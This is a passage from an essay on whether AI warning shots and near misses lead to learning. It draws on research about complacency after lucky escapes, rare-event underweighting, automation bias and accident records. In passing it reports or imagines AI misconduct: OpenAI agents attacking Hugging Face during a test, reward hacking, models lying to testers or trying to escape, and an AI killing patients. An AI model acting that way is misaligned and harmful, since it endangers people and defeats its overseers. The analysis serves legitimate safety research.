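The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw rather than something they observe. He was responding to the reaction to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had threatened its users. An AI that is too weak to do harm will look incompetent when it tries, and perhaps even sweet, like a small child making a threat. People can therefore disagree about whether the same event is an early sign of danger or a bug that is easy to patch. A promise to take the risk seriously after a warning shot commits a person to very little, because they will only call an event a warning shot if it convinces them.

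People read near misses in the same two ways. Several times during the Cold War, officers came close to ordering a nuclear attack. One can conclude that the world was lucky, or that the safeguards were good, because no nuclear weapon has destroyed a city since 1945.

An example with probabilities makes Gwern's point more exact. Suppose two people both think there is a 10% chance that the next generation of AI will be dangerous, and then a current model lies to its testers. The first thinks such a lie is three times as likely if the danger is real, so her estimate rises to 25%. The second thinks the lie is equally likely either way, because all language models occasionally say false things, so his estimate stays at 10%. Both reasoned correctly from what they believed about the lie.

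Gwern's argument is strongest for events that do no damage. Events in which an AI harms somebody, such as the Hugging Face attack, are harder to laugh off.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that even a deadly event could be confusing. She imagines an AI that runs hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive care patients because it decides they would be better off dead. The news would arrive one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a bad software update, and one victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest, and some people might start a debate about whether hospitals should keep such patients alive.

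Elmore concludes that people recognise an event as a warning only if they already have an idea of what it would mean. She knew the arguments about whether a machine could learn human language without built-in rules of grammar, so when she saw ChatGPT do it, she immediately thought that AI beyond human level would come in her lifetime. Within months, she left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US. Hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT since, and most of them did not react this way. She wants campaigners to teach a general understanding of AI risk, because nobody can predict which event will happen. She also finds it callous to hope for a disaster.

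People who have prepared themselves to see warnings may also see them where there are none. Some who share Elmore's fears worry that the public will stop listening if campaigners make too many alarming claims, and think campaigners should save such claims for when the evidence is strong. A good model of the risk should help people distinguish events that are cause for alarm from those that aren't.

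### Eight conditions for a useful warning

In 2026, researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI proposed eight conditions a warning shot must meet to lead to effective action. They applied seven of them to several possible events, including a pandemic someone causes with AI's help. The table gives their reasoning on the pandemic.

| Condition | What it means | An AI-caused pandemic |
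|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen. | Plausible. AI already widens the range of people who could work on dangerous pathogens, and safeguards are imperfect. |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to respond. | Doubtful. Governments could be overwhelmed by the pandemic while AI development carried on. |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression. | Yes. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. |
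| Sudden | It happens quickly enough for people to experience it as one moment. | Yes. |
| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what people thought plausible. | Yes. |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did. | A serious problem. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 and the 1918 flu came from. |
| Causes backlash | People turn against further AI development. | Unlikely. AI would help fight the disease, and people might want more of it. |
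| Response available | A workable policy has supporters ready to push for it. | Not graded, because it depends on preparation more than on the event. |

If an attacker used AI to help cause a pandemic, it might be hard to trace the attack to AI. The AI company could search its records for the conversations that helped the attacker, but it may not have kept them, or may prefer to hide them. A careful attacker could also divide the work among several accounts and models, or use a model that nobody monitors. A pandemic is therefore a poor warning about AI, even though it is one of the most frightening events on the list.

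The conditions also conflict. Elmore wants people to understand the risk beforehand, but the better they understand it, the less an event will surprise them. The most useful event may be one that contradicts what people expected and fits an explanation they have already heard and rejected, because they can then adopt that explanation when they change their minds.

The condition about backlash is open to dispute. It makes sense if the only adequate response is to stop building more capable AI. A pandemic that led to much better vaccines and stricter controls on biological research would fail it, even though many people would say the world had learned something. Anyone who uses these conditions to judge how well society learns should ask separately whether people responded and whether they stopped AI.

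### Could people respond without a disaster?

David Krueger, an AI researcher, argued in 2026 that people can come to recognise the danger of AI without a disaster. He has watched concern about AI grow steadily for more than fifteen years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. He argued that job losses could turn the public against AI even if no system ever escaped control. He thinks the main obstacle is that people aren't paying attention, which smaller incidents and public statements can change.

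Krueger also argues that politicians can wait for a disaster before acting on most dangers, because their own lives are not at risk, but an AI that escaped human control could kill them too. He therefore expects leaders who understand this to treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament.

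Krueger's example shows that leaders can understand a new danger in advance, but also that understanding it can make them race. They went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Unlike a bomb, AI might turn on its owner, which helps Krueger's case. But leaders would have to believe this of their own country's AI, and that is what people dispute. One reader objected that most people change their minds about such things only after something visceral, though vivid fiction might be enough.

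A critic of Elmore thinks both sides are looking for the wrong benefit from AI accidents, which are mainly valuable because they give engineers real failures to study and reproduce, something theory cannot replace. Aircraft investigators, for example, already have all the political support they need, and they study a crash to learn the details of what failed. The critic thinks society should deal with AI problems as they arise, while they are still small, as it has with earlier technologies.

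Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can learn from a failure only if they understand the machine. In 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a ground rehearsal. NASA traced the fire to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant pipe, and found that pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made it worse. NASA changed the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. *If Anyone Builds It* says that when an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside.

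This reply is strong but slightly overstated. The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack could read what the agents had written to each other, and OpenAI identified patterns of behaviour behind it. Crash investigators also learn a lot from cockpit recordings without examining the pilots' brains. But knowing that an AI was reward hacking is like knowing that a spacecraft caught fire. Engineers learn what to prevent, but much less about whether a given repair will work on the next model.

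Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are less worried for another reason. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that new abilities change the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt them, which took decades with electricity. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and airlines have rules and reasons to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect most failures to appear while few people depend on the system, and think ordinary regulation can deal with these failures. A commentary published by O'Reilly largely supports this view, and predicts that adoption outside the technology industry will be no faster than for other new technologies.

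Their argument works well for AI that does harm through the people who use it, but less well for harm that starts inside an AI company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the caution of hospitals and airlines could not slow them. Companies that use AI to develop better AI can also move much faster than their customers.

### What each view would predict for 2026

Few of these writers made a specific forecast for 2026, but their arguments lead to different expectations.

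| View | What it would predict for 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AIs that deceive people show almost no sign of it outside the laboratory. | People catch a deployed AI deceiving them and doing real harm. |
| Hubinger's critic | Clumsy AIs get caught deceiving people for limited ends, and some do serious damage. | Much more capable agents come into wide use and none gets caught. |
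| Yudkowsky | Alarming events happen, experts still disagree, and institutions that ignored earlier signs mishandle new ones. | One event produces broad agreement, and competent action follows. |
| Grace | Concern rises through argument and many small events, but more slowly than it should. | Concern stays flat or falls as the evidence grows. |
| Gwern and Elmore | People read each incident according to what they already believed. | Many people with no prior interest in AI risk change their minds over the same event. |
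| Krueger | Leaders start to act before any mass-casualty disaster, as they realise that they are in danger themselves. | Leaders say they accept the danger and speed up anyway. |
| Accidents as failure cases | Engineers find the causes of incidents, and their repairs hold in later models. | The same faults return in new forms. |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Incidents stay limited, and existing rules and defences absorb them. | Systems do serious harm before many people have adopted them. |

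Yudkowsky's and Grace's predictions are the hardest to tell apart from a single year of evidence, since both would expect more worry and more argument about whether it is justified. Krueger's prediction is easier to test, because governments and companies that believe AI threatens everyone, and don't merely say so, should be willing to give up something they want.

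## Experiments on near misses, rare events and reliable machines

Psychologists can test whether a lucky escape makes people careless. They give two groups the same facts about a danger, tell only one group about an earlier escape, and compare what the groups do. The participants are usually students or volunteers deciding about imaginary spacecraft, storms or small bets, so the results are better evidence about how one person reacts to a lucky escape than about how an AI company or a government would. They still have some relevance to institutions, because institutions are made up of people like these.

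### Mistaking luck for safety

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of an imaginary space mission. The manager was short of time and had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission succeeded, some that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be, and some that the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower only after the loss, although the manager's decisions were the same in all three versions.

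An organisation that judges its managers this way will promote people who take risks and get away with it. It will also learn nothing from its near misses, because nobody has to explain a success.

Dillon and Tinsley then had students play a game in which they operated a Mars rover. A severe sandstorm was almost certain, and driving through it carried a 40% chance of ruining the wheels. Half the students also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of those students drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

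A student who doubts the 40% figure should lower it when the rover keeps surviving storms. If the student thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 40% or 10%, which averages 25%, the estimate should fall to about 17% after three safe drives. This reasoning could defend the students who drove, but Dillon and Tinsley found that people with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. That is close to a pure case of complacency, because people who were learning from the evidence should have lowered their estimates too.

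*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports similar results for how people prepare for storms. In the first experiment, described in ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), about 100 people considered flood insurance for a house they had supposedly just bought on a hurricane-prone coast. One group knew nothing about earlier storms, another knew of a near miss the year before, and a third knew of near misses in each of the past three seasons. Across the research, people who knew about near misses protected themselves less. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), this was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public.

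That result casts doubt on the hope that experts will stay alert when others relax. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, claims that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened. People whose job is to investigate near misses may well do this, but the ratings by NASA staff suggest that not everyone with technical expertise does.

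### When an escape feels narrow

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) argued in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that a near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur take more risks afterwards, while those who see it as a disaster that almost occurred take more precautions. The study found this pattern in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, among people with different levels of expertise.

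They call a reassuring near miss resilient and an alarming one vulnerable. The same event can be seen either way, as with the Cold War's nuclear near misses. When OpenAI's security response cleared the agents' message board, a manager could have reported that the response worked, or that it had accidentally cut off a network nobody knew about.

People are more likely to find a near miss alarming when it shows signs of harm. In a later hurricane experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley compared people who knew of a harmless near miss, people who knew of one that had left obvious damage, and people who knew of none. Those who knew of a harmless near miss were the least likely to take precautions. They had also become more optimistic in general, which accounted for part of the effect, but their willingness to take risks had not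 changed.

If this applies to AI, a harmless incident could leave people worse prepared than no incident. A laboratory test in which a model tries to escape and fails could easily have this effect, since everyone can see that the barrier held. The developer would do better to report how close the model came to escaping and what would have happened with a weaker barrier.

People also differ in how they interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 online respondents, that predicted how individuals would respond to an imaginary near-disaster. In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, Kirshner (2021), working separately from Dillon and Tinsley, reports four studies on why near misses encourage risk. He attributes this effect to base-rate neglect, or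 giving too little weight to how often something generally happens. People neglect base rates more when they think about a situation in concrete detail than when they think about it abstractly, so a vivid account of one escape could distract them from the failure rate.

*On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* reports two experiments, with 51 and 104 people, that used a wheel of fortune. Players rated themselves as luckier when the wheel stopped close to a large penalty, although they had neither won nor lost anything.

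There is contrary evidence from real storms, however. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. Many residents evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on people's decisions about whether to leave. They had much more at stake than volunteers in an experiment, and they could follow the forecasts for Fran. Volunteers imagining a storm have little to consider except the earlier escape.

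Dillon adds that researchers still need to study how groups decide when some members remember a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one. This is usual in organisations. An engineer who spent the night fixing a fault may remember it very differently from an executive who heard the next morning that nothing had gone wrong, and the executive usually decides whether to continue.

BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems recorded during uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. NASA was better at recognising near misses, and less likely to count them as successes, when its leaders stressed the importance of the project and of safety. These were real missions, so the study avoids the main weakness of the experiments. But it wasn't randomised, and periods in which leaders stressed safety may have differed in other ways, such as following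 a recent accident.

### Rare dangers and everyday experience

Most AI users have used a system many times and seen it work, with no near misses to interpret. This raises the question of how people judge a rare danger from their own experience.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel a series of choices between two gambles. Half of the students read the outcomes and their odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble. Each click showed a random outcome from that gamble, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for money.

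In one problem, students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had tried the buttons. The table gives the results for all six problems. The last two columns show how many students chose the option that looks better if you ignore the rare outcome.

| Choice | Rare outcome | Option that looks better if the rare outcome is ignored | Chosen after reading the odds | Chosen after trying the buttons |
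|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or a certain 3 | Winning nothing (20%) | The 80% chance of 4 | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4, or 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 (20%) | The 25% chance of 3 | 36% | 56% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | Losing 32 (10%) | The 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or a certain loss of 3 | Losing nothing (20%) | The certain loss of 3 | 28% | 56% |
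| 10% chance of winning 32, or a certain 3 | Winning 32 (10%) | The certain 3 | 52% | 80% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32, or 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 (2.5%) | The 25% chance of 3 | 36% | 88% |

The differences are all in the same direction and average 36 percentage points. Only the difference in the second row is small enough that chance could easily explain it. People who learned from experience acted as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are, while people who read the odds tended to give rare outcomes too much weight.

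This was largely because people stopped too early. The median student clicked only 15 times per problem, divided between two buttons. In the fifth problem, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32-point prize. Across all problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability would suggest.

The same arithmetic applies to a dangerous technology. If a system has a 1% chance of failing each time someone uses it, the chance of no failure in 50 uses is 0.99^50, or about 60%. The chance of exactly one failure is about 31%, and the chance of two or more is about 9%.

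Suppose 100 companies each use the system 50 times and estimate the risk from their own results. About 60 will see no failures, 31 will put the risk at 2%, and nine will put it at 4% or more. The average estimate is right, but if each company decides alone, the ones that saw failures may hold back while the others go ahead. The companies that use the system most will then tend to be the ones that underestimated its risk.

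Sharing records would mostly solve this. The companies' 5,000 uses would include about 50 failures, and everyone could see that the risk was close to 1%. But most companies would know about the failures only from a report, and the people who use the system every day might trust their own experience more. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of doctors and parents who disagree about a vaccine. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 will have a seizure, while few doctors have ever seen it happen. Similarly, someone who uses an AI model for work may never have seen the worst behaviour that someone else has read about in a safety report. The two could disagree sharply about the model even if both had their facts right.

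Craig Fox and Liat Hadar questioned in 2006 whether people really give rare events too little weight, arguing that people simply see too few of them in small samples. If so, the students were reasoning well from poor evidence. Barron and Ursino (2013) describe this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* and argue that small samples are only part of the explanation.

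Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found a robust gap between choices made from experience and choices made from description, though its size varied with the kind of gamble. Small samples were the largest cause, as Fox and Hadar had argued, but some of the gap remained even when people's samples matched the true odds almost exactly. More data should therefore narrow the gap a great deal but not close it.

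People can make fairly good decisions about rare events when they know the odds. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2015) ran an online experiment in which people decided over several periods whether to insure against a hurricane. The participants knew the probability and size of the loss, and that neither would change. Most (63%) made choices consistent with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. But nobody can tell the public how likely the next AI model is to cause a loss, or how large that loss would be.

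The stakes in the button experiments were also tiny. A loss of 32 points cost a student 64 cents. Olschewski and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Future of Decisions From Experience* that researchers simplified these tasks largely to compare them with decisions people make when given written odds. Institutions have accident records, insurers and specialists in rare events, which the students lacked. But the students could always click again to learn more about the odds, which nobody can do with a catastrophe.

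### Watching a machine that usually works

People in the button experiments could see every outcome, but someone overseeing a reliable machine may stop looking and miss a failure. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Forty people took part in two experiments based on a simple flight simulator. In the first, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants were supposed to catch the faults that the system missed.

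For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Participants in the constant-reliability group caught about a third of the faults the automation missed, while those in the variable-reliability group caught about 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

In the second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly all the faults however reliable the automation was. So they were able to monitor it, but neglected it when they had other things to do. This seems reasonable for the participants, since attention is limited and the steering needed it constantly. People also use AI at work this way, handing a task to a system so that they can do something else.

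Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that both novices and experts become complacent and that practice alone does not prevent it. They also described automation bias, a related problem in which people miss something because a machine did not flag it, or follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions did not reliably prevent this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals. The finding about teams matters most for institutions, because the obvious remedy is a second reviewer, who may assume that the first one checked.

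A more reliable system can still be safer even if people check it less. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 tasks and its users catch 82% of them, so 18 get through. An improved version makes 50 errors, but its users have relaxed and catch only 33%, so about 34 get through. If the improved version made only ten errors, about seven would get through, fewer than with the original. Errors would have to fall by a factor of almost four to offset the drop in checking. The figures of 82% and 33% come from automation with variable and constant reliability, so this is only an illustration. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If the rare errors that remain are the most serious, as they would be with an AI that misbehaves only when the stakes are high, a falling error rate is a poor guide to the damage.

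Researchers have since found the same problem in people who check AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right category for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

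A trial with a language model showed a smaller effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) had 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received accurate advice, and the other half received advice with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. If the errors caused the whole difference, they lowered scores by roughly 23 percentage points in each affected case.

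The doctors in that trial clearly did not accept everything they read. The comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice made doctors do worse than they would have done alone. The 44 participants read written cases for about an hour, whereas in a hospital, colleagues, test results and the patient's progress can expose a mistake. But hospital doctors also have months or years to get used to an AI that is nearly always right, and an hour is hardly enough time for that.

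People who supervise real machines do respond when damage becomes visible. *Modeling risk perception for mars rover supervisory control* compares how NASA staff operated the Curiosity rover before and after they discovered damage to its wheels. It identifies four aspects of their work that changed with their perception of the risk, including how far the rover travelled and how often they used its autonomous driving. The staff could photograph the wheels to check for damage, but someone reviewing an AI agent's work may have no equivalent way to see the errors they missed.

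Supervisors can create visible failures on purpose. Some airport scanners insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, so that staff regularly have something to find and managers know how much they miss. An AI developer could do the same by hiding known errors among an agent's outputs and measuring how many reviewers catch. This would not prevent complacency altogether, but the developer would at least know how much the reviewers were checking.

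## Accident and disaster records: how much is learned and how long it lasts

A volunteer in an experiment may think about a near miss for only an hour and has little to lose. Space agencies, airlines, drug companies and homeowners have had real failures for decades, and researchers can check whether anything changed afterwards. But researchers cannot assign these failures at random, so they have to use statistics to separate learning from luck, which is difficult.

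### Organisations after failures and near misses

The orbital launch industry is a good place to look for learning because failures are expensive and almost impossible to hide. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, analysed more than 4,600 launches, including more than 400 failures, by 36 organisations between 1957 and 2004. Organisations became less likely to fail as they accumulated failures, especially large ones, but did not measurably improve as they accumulated successes. In passages reproduced in Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate Failure Part 1* (2012), Madsen and Desai explain that the improvement is relative to an organisation's own past. An organisation whose failure rate falls from 20% to 15% has learned something but is still less reliable than one that has always failed 5% of the time.

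Lessons from failure also seemed to last longer. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports Madsen and Desai's estimate that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures and 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, they would take about six years to lose half of what they learned from a failure, but only eight months for a success. The figures for success are hard to interpret because the organisations had learned so little from it in the first place.

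*Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) compares two space shuttle flights. On an Atlantis flight, a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster rocket, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little to follow up. When insulation broke off Columbia in early 2003, NASA lost the shuttle and its crew of seven. It then suspended flights, and a major investigation recommended 29 changes.

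However, part of Madsen and Desai's result may be a statistical illusion. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests the kind of calculation they and several other researchers used, which predicts the next failure from running totals of past successes and failures. The test data were 1,000 simulated attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failure, so no learning could have taken place. In one such dataset, each past failure still appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, three times the entire risk. Across 1,000 datasets, the effect was usually statistically significant.

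You can see one cause by grouping the attempts by how many failures came before them. Each group is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because the next attempt has one more past failure and so belongs to the next group. The failure therefore always comes when the group's count of past successes is highest, which makes past successes look harmful. Since the overall failure rate isn't rising, this apparent harm has to be offset in the calculation, which makes past failures look helpful.

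The same paper then used a different method on liver transplants to test whether a failed operation changed the results of the next few. It found no direct evidence of learning, and in some versions of the analysis one failure was associated with a higher chance of another. The paper did not reanalyse the launch data, and a test covering only the next few operations would miss lessons that take months of investigation. Still, the paper is a good reason not to rely on exact figures like the 89%.

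Garzón-Vico, Rosier and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development*, found that late-stage failures were the only failures that improved a company's later results, and that successes improved them more. A drug that fails late has usually taken years of work, so this supports the idea that companies learn most from costly failures, but the finding on successes contradicts Madsen and Desai. Related failures at other companies made a developer more likely to fail, whereas Madsen and Desai found that launch organisations learned from each other's failures. This conflict makes it hard to say whether to expect AI companies to learn from each other's accidents.

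Airlines have so few accidents that they have to learn mostly from near misses. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, used data from 1990 to 2007 to study how well US airlines do this. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category that was already known to have caused accidents, but they may not have learned from the others.

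In March 2000 the pilots of a Southwest flight to Burbank, California, made the kind of steep, fast approach that had worked before. The plane ran off the end of the runway, crashed through a fence and stopped near a petrol station. Investigators thought the same landing would probably have ended safely on a longer runway. If so, earlier such landings had shown only that the runways were long enough. An AI developer that learned as the airlines did would respond well to a familiar kind of jailbreak but badly to a kind of misbehaviour that had never hurt anyone.

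Even a serious accident may change an organisation only for a while. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler argued that organisations go through cycles of learning from their mistakes and forgetting what they learned. Earlier researchers had argued that organisations either learn or don't, according to University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Haunschild and her colleagues studied 146 drug companies, a third of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. In Avnet's *Never Again…*, Polidoro says that the companies with serious errors then applied for significantly fewer patents and did more drug testing.

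Patents lead to new products, so a company that reacts this way has a commercial reason to return to its old behavior. *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives Polidoro's account of how this happens. The press and the public lose interest, and the company's early success in preventing another failure gives it a false sense of security, which can weaken support for the reform that produced the success.

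### Floods and voters

The public also reacts to disasters and then relaxes. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, measured this with flood insurance in the United States, where ordinary home insurance excludes floods and people decide each year whether to buy separate cover. The federal government sets the price, and a flood hardly changes it, so if more people buy cover after a flood, they have probably become more worried about floods.

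Gallagher studied 643 large floods between 1990 and 2007. He compared the number of flood insurance policies per person in each flooded community with the number in the year before the flood. He controlled for lasting differences between communities and for anything that affected a whole state in a given year. The number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and peaked a year later at 9% above its starting level. After nine years, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. When the same place flooded again, the rise and fall repeated.

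The peak was also quite low. For every 100 households insured before a flood, about 109 were insured afterwards. The whole country had only about 5.5 million policies in 2007, so most uninsured households in a flooded town probably stayed uninsured.

Some of the decline is reasonable, because years without a flood are also evidence about the risk. Suppose a town has had floods in three of the past 50 years, or 6%. Another flood the next year raises this to 7.8%, and nine years without one then lower it to 6.7%. About a third of the increase should remain, but in Gallagher's data the whole increase had disappeared. He also simulated homeowners who used 50 years of flood records, and their behavior did not match that of real homeowners. He suggests that people forget old floods, or that newcomers never knew about them. Insurance fell back faster in growing communities, but counties that many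 people had moved into did not differ significantly from the others.

Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one showed about a third of the effect, and it lasted six years. People there reacted just as strongly whether or not the flooded town had a similar flood history, so they seem to have responded to the news more than to what it implied about their own risk. Expensive floods had no larger effect than less expensive ones, which counts against the idea that people learn most from costly failures. But all these floods were bad enough for the president to declare a disaster, so even the less expensive ones may have been frightening.

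People may remember evidence better when it arrives close together. In a later summary of his work, Gallagher (2014) contrasts floods, which come decades apart, with a cluster of cancer cases in another researcher's study. The cases all came within three years, and people's beliefs changed roughly as standard theory predicts. A burst of AI incidents in one year might therefore teach people more than the same number spread over thirty years.

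Governments could make up for the public's short memory by preparing in quiet years, but they have little political reason to. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US disaster spending with election results. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparation, although each dollar of preparation prevented an estimated $15 or so of later damage. This does not mean that voters oppose preparation, since they can see relief arriving but can't see the flood that a better levee prevented.

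### Nuclear accidents after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

An industry can have fewer accidents and still have a serious problem with its largest ones. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) lists 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimates the cost of each in 2013 dollars, counting every death as $6 million. Most of its statistics are based on accidents that cost at least $20 million.

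The rate of these accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped noticeably after Chernobyl in 1986, and then stayed roughly flat. By 2015 it was between 0.002 and 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, or about one accident a year worldwide.

The size of accidents changed earlier, around 1980, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million. But the largest accidents became far larger relative to the rest. For accidents after 1980, Wheatley and colleagues found that the chance of one costing more than x million dollars, given that it costs at least $20 million, is about:

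(20/x)^0.55

About 28% of these accidents would therefore cost more than $200 million, 8% more than $2 billion and 2% more than $20 billion. About one in seven would cost over ten times the median. Before 1980, the chance of a large accident fell exponentially with its size, and on a simple exponential curve only about one in a thousand would cost over ten times the median. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents.

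After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants introduced control-room simulators, their own risk models and new emergency procedures. Wheatley and colleagues think these reforms may explain why moderate accidents became rarer, but they note that safety improvements in complex systems often suppress small failures and lead to occasional extreme ones. If AI follows the same pattern, fixing ordinary faults might not prevent a catastrophe.

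However, the evidence for such a trade-off is weak. Estimates for the largest accidents depend mostly on a few cases, and Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge enormous uncertainty. The median may also have fallen partly because plants began to report more small accidents. The drop in frequency after Chernobyl is better evidence of learning, though it too cannot show which reform, if any, was responsible.

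Engineers had also underestimated the danger. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) uses a cautious engineering estimate of one large release of radioactive material per 100,000 reactor-years. That rate implies about 0.1 such releases in the history of nuclear power. There have been between two and four, depending on how one counts the reactors at Fukushima. If the estimate were right, the chance of two or more independent releases would be about 0.5%.

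### Which failures get into the records

All of these studies depend on someone having recorded the failures. Wheatley and colleagues searched published English-language sources, and many accidents costing less than $20 million appear to be missing from their data. Official severity ratings exist for 74% of the Western European accidents they found but only 20% of the North American ones.

People have good reasons to keep quiet about failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* cites the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%. When she asked what share were treated as blameworthy, they said 70% to 90%. She concluded that many failures go unreported and nobody learns from them.

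Counts of reported failures can therefore rank organisations in the wrong order. Suppose one AI company has 50 incidents and reports 80% of them, while another has 100 and reports 20%. The public sees 40 incidents at the first company and 20 at the second, so the more dangerous company looks twice as safe. Madsen and Desai cite evidence that organisations that do not punish people for failures report more errors but have fewer serious ones.

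Trends can mislead in the same way. If reforms cut incidents from 100 a year to 60 but raise the share that people report from 30% to 60%, the reported number rises from 30 to 36. Someone who looked only at the reports would conclude that the reforms had failed.

Even complete counts should be compared with how much people use the system. Madsen and colleagues discuss a month of radar-style surveillance at four American airports, which recorded every time two aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had 21 of these near misses and Memphis had five. But Atlanta had far more traffic, so its rate was about 8 per 100,000 encounters between aircraft, compared with about 30 at Memphis. Even then, a high rate could mean either that collisions are likely or that pilots and controllers are good at working in tight spaces.

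The number of reported AI incidents rises as people use more AI, and a developer that watches its agents closely will find more misbehaviour than one that doesn't. If the public or regulators punish whichever company reports the most, they give every company a reason to look less carefully.

### How far the results apply to AI

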